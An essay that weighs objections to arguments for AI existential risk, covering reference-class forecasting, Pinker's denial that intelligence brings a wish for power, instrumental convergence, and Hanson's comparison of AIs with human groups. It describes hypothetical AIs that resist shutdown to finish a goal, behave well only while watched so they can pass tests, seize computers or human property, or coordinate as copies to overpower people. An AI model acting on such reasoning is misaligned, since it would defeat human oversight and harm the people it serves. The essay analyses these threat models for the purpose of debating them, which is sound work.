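One objection is that AI research can proceed by small bets. A chess engine, a chatbot and an image generator were separate projects, and the Kelly criterion lets a gambler bet more money as her winnings grow. This objection holds if each failure harms only the project that failed, but dividing the research doesn't reduce the stake if any one project could destroy everything. Fifty independent projects, each with a 1 per cent chance of ruin, have about a 40 per cent chance of ruin between them. Small steps are safer only if the early ones show people which later ones to avoid, and advocates doubt that people can learn enough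 from weaker systems.

Giving up AI is also a gamble, because AI might reduce other risks to civilisation. Suppose that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation and that nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of doing so this century. If AI could cut the nuclear risk to 9.9 per cent, it would remove a thousand times as much risk as it added. A rule against staking everything is no help when both choices do so, and one has to compare the probabilities. On Buterin's estimate of 8 or 9 per cent for AI, it would have to remove nearly all of the nuclear risk to be worth building on these grounds. Alexander could add that a society that waits can usually change its mind later, unless some other disaster comes first. But a country that gives up AI may still be exposed to its dangers, because a rival may build it anyway.

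Finally, the rule applies to AI only if AI can cause ruin, which many critics deny. An activist in 1975 who believed that nuclear power would end civilisation could have appealed to the same rule. Alexander's argument therefore passes the test of generality but doesn't show that AI can cause ruin. For that he needs an argument about AI in particular, such as the ones from agency and concealment, which critics can dispute in the usual way.

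### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky and Hanson have disagreed for years about whether anyone can take an outside view of AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (2005) maintained that no past situation was similar enough and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result ought to be. Hanson replied by proposing a reference class of events that somebody predicted while saying that nothing else was similar to them. One could count how many of those events happened and get a useful estimate without knowing anything else about AI.

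If most such predictions failed, an advocate's insistence that AI is unlike anything before would itself be a reason for doubt. But Yudkowsky objected that Hanson chose the class already having a good idea of what he would find. He asked why one shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of cases existed, so whoever compiled one would have to decide which cases counted, and would probably recall the ones that suited their thesis. He would trust an outside view only when one could look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

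Hanson later based a forecast on four past transitions, the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extrapolating from this, he expected the next era's economy to double every week or two. He also came close to making an accusation of special pleading in advance, warning readers to expect excuses for why the next transition was an exception and reminding them of the dot-com companies to which the old rules supposedly did not apply.

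Yudkowsky called the ensuing dispute "reference class tennis" because each side can answer the other's reference class with one of its own. The table lists three classes from that dispute.

| Proposed by | Reference class | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Much faster growth, with only moderate inequality between those who start early and everyone else |
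| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the shift from evolution's designs to human ones | A change so large that forecasts based on the past will look far too cautious |
| taw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil | Nothing of the kind will happen |

Whichever forecast comes true, its supporters can say afterwards that they chose the right reference class. People can also dispute what belongs in a class. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *the weak inside view* suggested that a closer look would turn up many more than four shifts, including the evolution of multicellular life. The entry *inside outside view* describes one forecaster who compares the internet with agriculture and another who compares it with television. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to the outside view.

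Yudkowsky offered his own reference class only to make this point. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that this would yield only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. Hanson denied that he had been trying to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features whose value is widely known and inside views on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky's argument depended on "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson wanted to know how well other people had done when they used those concepts.

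Yudkowsky argues persuasively that distant analogies are weak, but his point applies to optimism as well as to fear. An advocate who welcomes nanotechnology because most past inventions did more good than harm is taking an outside view of it. If he refuses to take an outside view of AI because AI is new, he needs to explain why nanotechnology isn't too new as well. He can avoid the double standard by reasoning about causes in both cases, for instance by arguing that nanotechnology has no goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason of this kind when they say that other technologies don't think for themselves.

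Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed that people stop using the phrase, though he had once urged them to take the outside view far more often. He found that it originally meant forecasting from a reference class but had come to cover extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of things people called outside views and things they called inside views both included the same well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved reference classes. The other uses gave different methods the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research.

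Kokotajlo thought that all of these methods had their uses, and asked only that people name the one they meant. An analogy, for example, is like a reference class but with lower standards, since it may rest on a few loosely similar cases. By that definition, Aaronson's comparison with nuclear power and Hanson's forecast from four transitions are both analogies. Either can be a reason to start out sceptical of an alarm about AI, but there is far less evidence behind them than behind a prediction that a student who has always finished a day before the deadline will do so again.

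A reviewer of the proposal agreed that people should be more specific but thought that banning the phrase went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism". Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his own proposal. Another reader kept using both terms, with "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning about mechanisms. By that usage, critics who cite the record of past alarms are taking an outside view, while applying Alexander's rule to AI requires an inside view of how it might cause ruin.

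## Pinker's objection: intelligence does not bring a wish for power

Steven Pinker argues against the AI exception from both the outside and the inside view. His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which charts long-run gains in health, wealth and safety, has a chapter on existential threats, and Pinker adapted it into an essay for the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. He makes four arguments about AI:

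- It is one more entry on a growing list of imagined menaces.
- Intelligence does not supply a goal of domination.
- A system clever enough to take over would not be foolish enough to misread its instructions.
- Engineers test a machine before they put it in charge of anything important.

### The list of menaces

Pinker writes that for decades people feared overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, and that now they also hear about nanobots, robots that enslave us, AI, and teenagers who brew viruses in their bedrooms. He compares the fear of AI to the Y2K bug. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that old programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail, causing planes to crash and power stations to shut down. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing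 went wrong.

Pinker doubts that the Y2K repairs averted a disaster, because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and still had no problems. They may have benefited from software that others had repaired, but they are still something like a control group. No such comparison would be possible for superintelligence if one out-of-control system could harm countries that had never built one.

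Pinker also explains why the list keeps growing. People judge how likely a disaster is partly by how easily they can picture it, and they take commentators who predict doom more seriously than calmer ones, who seem naive. Pinker thinks an expert who gives an unprecedented event a probability of one in a thousand is expressing only how confident they feel. He adds that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion.

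The objection is that the reasons for fearing AI would justify too many other fears. If a vivid story of disaster were enough, people would have to fear nanobots as well. But Yudkowsky and Soares single out AI because they expect it to have goals of its own, so Pinker still has to show that this difference is unreal or harmless. He also singles out some dangers himself, treating climate change and nuclear war as real and unsolved, unlike "exotic scenarios with minuscule or unknown probabilities". If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, however, nobody can say that it is minuscule.

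Pinker also objected to how people worried about AI reason, in an email exchange that the political writer Richard Hanania published in 2023. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a blog post whose author largely agrees with him, quotes a passage in which he accuses them of piling one dubious assumption on another until their reasoning no longer rests on experience. A conclusion does become less likely when it depends on many uncertain steps. One of the assumptions he doubts most is that a superintelligence would want power.

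### Intelligence and dominance

Pinker thinks of intelligence as the ability to reach goals, which have to come from somewhere else. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a desire for dominance because evolution produced both, and that an engineer who designs an intelligent machine need not add the second. He was already making this objection in 2014, when he complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Häggström, 2019, *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*). In the exchange with Hanania, he said that only a clueless engineer would find it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power.

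Pinker objects that the agency criterion does not fit AI. He can accept the weak reading, that a machine pursues the goals people give it, but he denies the strong reading, that it would pursue power against their wishes.

Advocates accept Pinker's premise. Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker concludes that a superintelligence need not want to rule, while Bostrom concludes that it need not want anything people would approve of. Both conclusions follow, but neither establishes what an actual system will want.

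### Instrumental convergence

The main reply to Pinker is that a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. The thesis is that a great many final goals give an agent reason to adopt the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

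Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine with the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unsolved. Suppose that the machine has a 10 per cent chance of finishing on its own computers and a 60 per cent chance if it takes over many more. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. The figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

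| Plan | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Use its own computers and accept the risk of shutdown | $0.8 \times 0.1 = 8\%$ |
| Take over other computers and accept the same risk | $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ |
| Take over other computers and prevent shutdown | $1 \times 0.6 = 60\%$ |

A machine whose only goal is to finish the proof will prefer the last plan. It doesn't hate its operators, and it values its own survival only because it can't finish the proof if it is off. The calculation would be the same if the task were to cure a disease or make paper clips.

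The sums change if the operators are watching. If trying to take over other computers raised the chance of shutdown to 90 per cent, the machine would have only a 6 per cent chance of finishing and would do better to stay within its limits. The same machine might therefore behave well while it is weak and badly once nobody can stop it, which is why advocates put little trust in good behaviour from weak systems. The sums also depend on the goal. An agent that only has to book a conference venue by Friday, and is nearly certain to succeed, gains almost nothing by seizing more computers. An agent that also cared about the law or its operators' wishes would treat the seizure itself as a drawback.

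Instrumental convergence therefore answers Pinker's claim that a takeover needs a megalomaniac, but it does not show that any particular system will attempt a takeover. That depends on the system's goals, how far ahead it plans and what it can do without being caught or stopped.

The reply also fits a scenario that Pinker quotes. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped write. In the passage, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment, and kills them with biological weapons. One can find this far-fetched for many reasons, but Consensus-1 has no alpha-male psychology and kills people because they are in the way of its factories.

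Olle Häggström, who wrote the 2019 post, finds it hard to forgive Pinker for passing over the point. At a panel discussion in Brussels in October 2017, Häggström explained the difference between instrumental and final goals, and he says that minutes later Pinker made the mistake this explanation was meant to prevent. In the forum thread *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, a reader who loves Pinker's books has the same complaint and is saddened that Pinker has argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

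Some critics of the thesis know it well. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people have defined it so vaguely that it may never have yielded a real prediction about the world. He thinks even the best reading he can find is a poor guide to how AI systems behave, though arguments for an AI takeover still rely heavily on it. He would replace it with something closer to the evidence. He also places it in a class of sweeping predictions made before there was any data, few of which succeeded. This part of his case has the usual weakness of depending on how the class was chosen.

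A reader of the exchange with Hanania raised a more technical objection. An agent with coherent preferences provably acts as if it were maximising some function, but that function need not be simple. Minsky's machine is dangerous because it has only one goal. A human mathematician also wants to finish the proof, but she wants to keep her friends and stay out of prison too, and it doesn't occur to her to take over the world's computers. If training gives AI systems a similar variety of aims, most of their tendency to seek power could disappear. This objection supports Pinker's position better than his remarks about alpha males do, but it works only if the other aims are strong enough and include people's welfare.

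### Understanding an instruction and being moved by it

Pinker directs much of his scorn at the paper-clip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paper clips and turns everything, including people, into them. He finds the story contradictory because the machine is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet wreaks havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. In the book, he says that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so engineers could not forget to install these abilities in an intelligent system.

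Pinker again argues that the fear does not fit AI, because a system that made such a blunder would be too stupid to be dangerous. This is persuasive against scenarios in which the machine misunderstands its instructions. Today's language models usually understand that someone who asks for more paper clips does not want people turned into paper clips, so a disaster that depends on their taking the request literally looks less likely than it once did.

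But a system can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. Suppose a bank pays its staff a bonus for every insurance policy they sell. A salesman knows that the manager wants satisfied customers, but he sells policies to people who will never be able to claim on them. Explaining the manager's wishes again wouldn't stop him. A cleverer salesman would understand those wishes better, but he would also be better at hiding what he was doing. Advocates fear that training could similarly produce an AI that knows what its makers want but pursues something else, because the training rewarded something slightly different from what they intended.

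In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, Scott Aaronson points out that Pinker's arguments conflict here. Pinker says that intelligence is a set of tools that comes with no particular motive. If so, Aaronson asks, why couldn't a vast intelligence serve a goal that looks insane to us? People have often used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. Pinker can avoid the contradiction by saying that intelligence includes the ability to balance whatever goals one has. But that ability helps people only if their welfare is among the goals. A machine could skillfully balance the speed of paper-clip production against the quality of the wire while giving no weight to human welfare.

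### Testing before use

Pinker's remaining argument is that the scenarios require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. He wrote in 2019 that no one builds a complex machine to achieve one thing at the expense of everything else, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. He is again charging that the criteria do not fit AI, or at least AI as competent people would build it. His argument also contains a hint of the other charge, because almost any powerful machine would be dangerous if its designers left out every safeguard.

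His readers pointed out that safeguards often arrive late. In the exchange with Hanania, Pinker had mentioned the ground-fault interrupter, which cuts off the current before it can electrocute someone. One reader replied that people had electricity at home for decades before anyone invented the device, and that many died in fires and by electrocution during that time. Early aircraft were also extremely unsafe, and engineers made them safer by studying crashes that killed thousands of people. This record supports Pinker where a society can survive its early accidents, but it is much less reassuring where a single accident could wipe that society out.

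Testing also has to be able to find the fault. A food processor cannot tell that it is being tested, but an AI system that met the concealment criterion could behave well just to pass the test. Judging how far AI agents already behave like this requires evidence that Pinker did not have in 2018.

Aaronson doubts that the makers would be so careful. People did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable to them at the time. A dangerous AI would also be harder to contain than a bomb, because anyone could copy its code, and a single careless or malicious group would be enough to cause harm. Aaronson thinks that anyone who proposes building a good AI to neutralise the bad ones is close to agreeing with the people who worry about AI. He did not count himself among the most worried, and when he wrote the review he expected more ordinary threats to arrive long before AI became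 humanity's worst problem.

### Complaints about Pinker's scholarship

Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, published a long rebuttal of the chapter in 2018 and a shorter version in the magazine Salon in January 2019. Häggström recommends both, and accuses the chapter of "bad scholarship" and of claims that range from misleading to false. Much of the criticism concerns how Pinker used his sources. Torres objected that Pinker cites hardly any scholars of existential risk and relies on popular articles, including one on superintelligence that Torres had written for general readers. He also objected that Pinker lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the AI researchers who are not worried, although Russell does worry about badly designed systems.

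Other complaints are about the argument. Torres says that Pinker attacks straw men and frames the dispute as one between optimists and pessimists, when many people who fear superintelligence look forward to long lives, abundance and the settlement of space. Pinker does acknowledge in the chapter that high-tech warnings often come from scientists and technologists, but Torres is right that nobody can dismiss these people as enemies of technology. Torres adds that Bostrom describes doom as the default outcome only if nobody solves the problem of controlling superintelligence, so Bostrom too treats the danger as a problem to solve.

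Pinker answered that Torres had not defended himself against his arguments, but had only appealed to people who agreed with him. He called the threat from AI completely hypothetical and said that most AI researchers dismissed it, which the book supports with a list of names and a survey. The article in which Russell raised the danger also gave reasons for optimism and listed five ways people would manage it. Pinker sees a trick in this that he thinks is common among people who spread fear of AI. They imagine an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs safeguards.

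Russell's optimism doesn't show that Pinker is right. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will stand because she expects her colleagues to check the calculations, and still be alarmed at the thought of nobody checking. Pinker and Russell agree that AI needs safeguards, but they disagree about whether ordinary engineering will supply them without anyone raising an alarm. The complaints about citations don't affect that question. Pinker could have read the literature carelessly and still be right about AI, although a careful reading would have shown him that its arguments did not depend on AI having a lust for power.

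### Pinker's position in 2026

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward showmanship. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paper-clip maximiser. According to the letter's subtitle, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive".

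Pinker's tone has changed more than his conclusion. In 2018 he compared the fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, and in November 2026 he was writing about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, has Alexander and Pinker agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. None of this contradicts Pinker's earlier essay, which dismissed only the idea that AI would wipe people out. He is also still asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) lists that question first among the topics of a podcast interview with him.

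Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, gives more weight to another of Pinker's arguments, that advocates treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability, and that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated how far it would go. Alexander adds that abilities tend to rise together. Researchers have found a general factor of intelligence in rats and primates as well as people, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets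 and forecast politics best, often without special training.

Alexander is persuasive about ability, but this part of his reply doesn't address Pinker's older argument about motives. GPT-9 could be far more intelligent than any human and still not want power. But if a system has an open-ended goal, greater ability makes an attempt to take over more likely to succeed.

Pinker also doubts that ability would be enough, since even a brilliant plan for self-improvement might require a new chip factory, raw materials and a good deal of human help. According to Robbins's scorecard, Pinker treats AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Aaronson had answered the general point in 2018 by imagining a mammoth that looks at the first humans and notes that it is much bigger and stronger. In the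 short run the mammoth would have been right not to worry, because intelligence does not produce spears by itself, and humans needed somewhere between ten thousand and a million years to become a catastrophe for other large animals. An AI that had to build its own factories from nothing might also need a long time, but an AI that people had already put in charge of their factories would not.

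## Hanson's objection: the same fears apply to people and organisations

Robin Hanson accepts much of what Pinker denies. He expects AI systems to become rich and capable, and perhaps to run civilisation one day, but he points out that people already live among strangers who might outdo or rob them. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, and he is at least as keen on technology as the advocates. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he complains that fear has held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering and deprived us of flying cars. He thinks it is no coincidence that computers, which hardly anyone feared, have advanced the most.

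He made his objection in a blog post, *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), and at greater length in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which Quillette published in April 2023. It can be set out like this:

1. People fear that AI systems will outcompete them, seize their property or drift away from their values.
2. Each of these fears applies equally to immigrants, later generations, firms or armies.
3. We do not restrain those groups on such grounds.
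4. So we should not restrain AI on such grounds either.

In the 2022 post Hanson notes that people have often had similar worries about admitting too many foreigners or about letting the young question inherited traditions. In the Quillette essay he takes the fears one at a time and usually finds a human counterpart.

| Fear about AI | Human counterpart | What Hanson relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems turn on their owners | Military coups, managers who steal from shareholders | Testing, monitoring and liability |
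| AI persuades people of anything | Advertisers and video-game designers | Rival persuaders and trusted advisers |
| AI systems seize property | Workers who could rob retirees | Punishment and fear of further seizures |
| AI managers serve themselves | Human managers whom distant owners cannot watch | Incentives |

The title of the 2022 post refers to a separate argument about timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that they would have known too little to help and should have saved their resources. At the time, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and his argument is weaker if it is closer.

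The third premise is doubtful as it stands. Countries limit immigration, break up monopolies and put armies under civilian command, and Hanson himself would extend liability law to AI failures that hurt outsiders. He needs only the narrower claim that we do not forbid these groups from becoming more capable until someone guarantees they will be harmless. For example, no country forbids people to have children until it can be sure of the children's values. Hanson thinks the people he calls "doomers" demand such a guarantee for AI.

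### Why workers do not rob retirees

Hanson observes that working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their assets, asking "What have retirees done for us lately?" He calls this a grabby revolution, and thinks any coalition might attempt one if it believed it had enough force on its side for the moment.

An advocate might answer that people love their parents and think murder is wrong, while an AI might do neither. But Hanson says that economists do not see altruism as the main reason such revolutions are rare. Laws and norms work mostly through the threat of punishment and disapproval. A revolution is also hard to coordinate, and the people who start one should fear that it will make the next one, against them, easier. He adds that even very powerful organisations usually seek broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards.

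Even workers with no altruism could have a reason not to rob retirees. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 40 workers and 20 retirees, and each retiree has £300,000 in savings. If the workers take everything, each gains £150,000. But each worker also expects to retire with £300,000, and there is some probability $q$ that the next generation will follow their example. The expected loss is £300,000 × $q$, so robbery pays only if $q$ is below one half, even if the fighting costs the workers nothing.

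An AI that never expects to become weak or useless has a $q$ of zero, so it has no reason to fear being next. Guive Assadi and Daniel Filan argue about this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, and he thinks that AIs with property of their own would be reluctant to undermine everyone else's. His example is Alaska, where all the property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and share it out, but then every owner in the country would wonder who was next. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that this fear makes expropriation unattractive even when it would be easy.

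Filan replies that an Alaskan is much like any other American, whereas AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and humans who do none. Robbing people who produce nothing would not reduce production. Assadi answers that the less capable AIs will themselves become obsolete, so they won't want a norm under which the useless lose everything. The most capable AIs might also hold back, because the weaker ones could strike or demand higher wages. Filan finds it plausible that AI progress will continue after humans become obsolete. But he also suspects that AIs will be easier to upgrade than people, since nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded, and an AI that expected to be upgraded indefinitely would have less to fear.

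Assadi doesn't want to rely too much on Hanson's example of the retirees, because humans have special norms about the old. If Assadi is right, the example may depend more on affection and custom than Hanson allows, and an AI might not share either.

### Agency rents

Hanson also considers AIs that obey the law but serve their own interests. Such an AI could collect agency rents, which are what an agent gains because its employer can't see its work. Suppose a garage repairs a car in four hours and bills for six. The customer can't tell, and the pay for the two extra hours is an agency rent. An AI that ran a factory could similarly divert some of the factory's resources, and the owners would have to offer it incentives not to, as they do with human managers.

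Some people fear that these rents would grow as AIs became more intelligent than their owners. Hanson says that the economics literature "so far offers no support for this claim". He had argued about this in 2019 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By Hanson's account in the AI Impacts interview, he took Christiano to be saying that agency problems get much worse when the agent is very smart. Christiano replied that he was worried about how wealth would be redistributed and had not meant an agency problem, which baffled Hanson.

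Hanson's claim is plausible for garages. A brilliant mechanic can't overcharge by much if an equally brilliant one across the road will give a second opinion, so the rent depends more on competition and on what the customer can check than on the mechanic's intelligence. But economists' failure to find that smarter agents extract larger rents is weak evidence about AI, because they have studied humans, who differ little in intelligence compared with the gap that advocates have in mind. Second opinions are also less useful if they come from another copy of the same AI. And a theory of agency rents covers only part of what worries advocates, who also fear that an AI would keep what it was entrusted with, not just overcharge for its work.

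### The charge of othering

Hanson thinks people fear AIs more than each other partly because of prejudice. He uses "othering" to mean marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He argues that people do this when they expect a conflict or a chance to dominate and hope to do better by refusing to trade or negotiate with the other side. He thinks the last few centuries show that trading with enemies and bringing them into one's own world usually works better.

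He also rejects the comparison between AIs and invading aliens. In the "mind children" essay he says AIs will be our descendants, because we are giving them our culture, including laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He imagines someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth because people in space might outnumber those who stayed behind, or even kill them. Hanson thinks it makes no sense to take sides against space people before there are any. But the fact that AIs descend from us would give us little protection from them. A parent with good evidence that a future child would be murderous would have reason to worry, whether or not natural selection favoured such a child.

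The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* and reconstructs it in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for their own group.

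Carlsmith disputes the second step. He points out that Yudkowsky and people like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that they are made of silicon. They are afraid of what an AI might do. Some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, you may reasonably try to keep power out of his hands. People often say racism is wrong because it overlooks something all humans share, so anyone who alleges a similar prejudice against AIs has to show what AIs share with us. Carlsmith also notes that everyone draws the line somewhere. Hardly anyone thinks a Furby, a talking toy, should get the vote because someone programmed it to say "Biden".

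### Whether human successors share more of our values

Hanson argues on two grounds that AIs and future humans may not be so different. He expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because developers will want them to fit into jobs and other roles that humans have shaped. He also expects humans to become stranger. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a blog post from April 2023, he argues that human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive today could then come into conflict with more powerful descendants who do not share their values.

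Hanson writes that AI "isn't the fundamental problem" in fears about long-run change. In his view, anyone who fears strange successors should fear them with or without AI, and should consider stopping change altogether or creating a world power to control it. When he put this to his readers, most presumed that even unaligned humans would share far more of our values than AI would, but Hanson complained that they could say little about why.

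Biology gives our descendants something in common with us that AIs lack. However far human culture drifts, people will probably go on feeling hunger and pain for a long time, and nearly all of them will have depended on an adult as children. An AI resembles us only as far as its training makes it. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with values like ours. A con man can also fit into human roles without sharing the values of the people around him. But biology is a weak guarantee of good values, since people with ordinary needs and affections have committed genocide. Hanson asks his readers how sure they are that human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. It is reasonable to fear an AI's values more than our descendants', but Hanson is right that we have little reason to be complacent about them.

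### Whether law restrains the strongest party

Carlsmith's other objection is that the legal and social incentives Hanson relies on may stop protecting humans if AIs hold most of the hard power. The police can arrest a billionaire because he is weak compared with the state. If AIs ran the police, the army and the power stations, the law would bind them only as far as they were willing to enforce it against one another. Workers do enforce laws that protect retirees, which supports Hanson, but they have parents and expect to retire themselves, and AIs would not share those reasons.

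Assadi argues in the AXRP interview that stronger societies have seldom taken everything from weaker ones. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, and the royals of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. By one early account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until the nobleman Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these conquerors had a use for the people they spared. The farmers paid taxes and the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to govern, whereas the humans Assadi imagines may do no useful work and live off their investments.

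Other cases went much worse. Thomas Jefferson encouraged the Cherokee to take up modern farming so that they would need less land, and they also adopted a government similar to the American one. Settlers moved in anyway, and under Andrew Jackson the United States broke its agreements and took the land. Assadi thinks this was irrational as well as unjust, since it gave every tribe further west a reason not to trust the Americans. But the Cherokee had done much of what he proposes for humans and AIs, and the law did not protect them. He thinks the near-destruction of the Tasmanians by British settlers is the closest match to what advocates fear. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system. He expects humans and AIs to have shared such a system for a long time before the gap between them grows that wide.

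Filan worries about a chain reaction, because property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. If a hundred AIs each decided independently, with a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to seize human property, the chance that at least one would start would be about 39 per cent ($1 - 0.995^{100}$). Assadi hopes that the other AIs would police the offender.

Existing law may not even give AIs a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this law will probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to attack whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war 1, while a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Attacking then earns one point more than holding back, whatever the other side does.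 Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can, so that the two sides can make a series of small, profitable trades. If trade added 2 to the value of peace, each side would do better to hold back as long as the other did.

Hanson agrees that it would be dangerous to enslave AIs who might resent it, because they could revolt. He thinks owners would give up little by freeing them, since AIs would multiply so easily that competition would keep their wages near subsistence. But on Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs today lack the legal standing that makes peace worthwhile for firms and immigrants. Lawmakers would have to grant AIs that standing before Hanson's comparison held in this respect, and trade with AIs would protect humans only as long as humans had something to offer.

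### Copies, speed and the need for allies

A general who wants to stage a coup needs soldiers who will follow him, and Hanson doubts that AIs would be natural allies against humans. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defends him by comparing AIs to clever people, who could in principle unite to defeat everyone else but have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group.

Daniel Kokotajlo disagrees in *Linkpost*, a forum thread about Hanson's 2022 post. He thinks AIs could gang up on humans even while competing with each other, as European colonisers ganged up on native peoples and humans ganged up on horses. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out serving particular horses.

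Kokotajlo responded with an imaginary island called Atlantis, which Europeans discover in 1500. Cliffs surround it, so nobody can invade. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to understand European ideas. They may fire a gun but may not learn how to make one. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the entire economy. Every step was gradual and happened on the Atlanteans' terms, yet Kokotajlo thinks they should expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, long before 1800. His story is good evidence that a peaceful start in a subordinate role guarantees very little. But he assumes that the Europeans would side with each other against the Atlanteans, and Hanson's defenders doubt that AIs would side with each other against humans.

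Copying makes that assumption more plausible for AIs than for people. None of Hanson's human examples involves copies, whereas a company can run a million copies of one model. Kokotajlo suggests that AIs may have similar values for this reason, or because developers trained them in similar ways. Suppose a general's plot needs a thousand soldiers, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 23,000 ($0.99^{1000}$). If they are copies that all decide alike, it is 99 per cent. Uniformity would help if the model were loyal, since every copy would refuse to take part, but it would also make much more depend on getting one design right.

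Copying also gives AIs more to gain from conquest. Filan points out that Americans who seized Alaska could not use it to make more of themselves, but AIs could run more copies on the computers they captured. Assadi replies that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the victims could threaten to destroy theirs.

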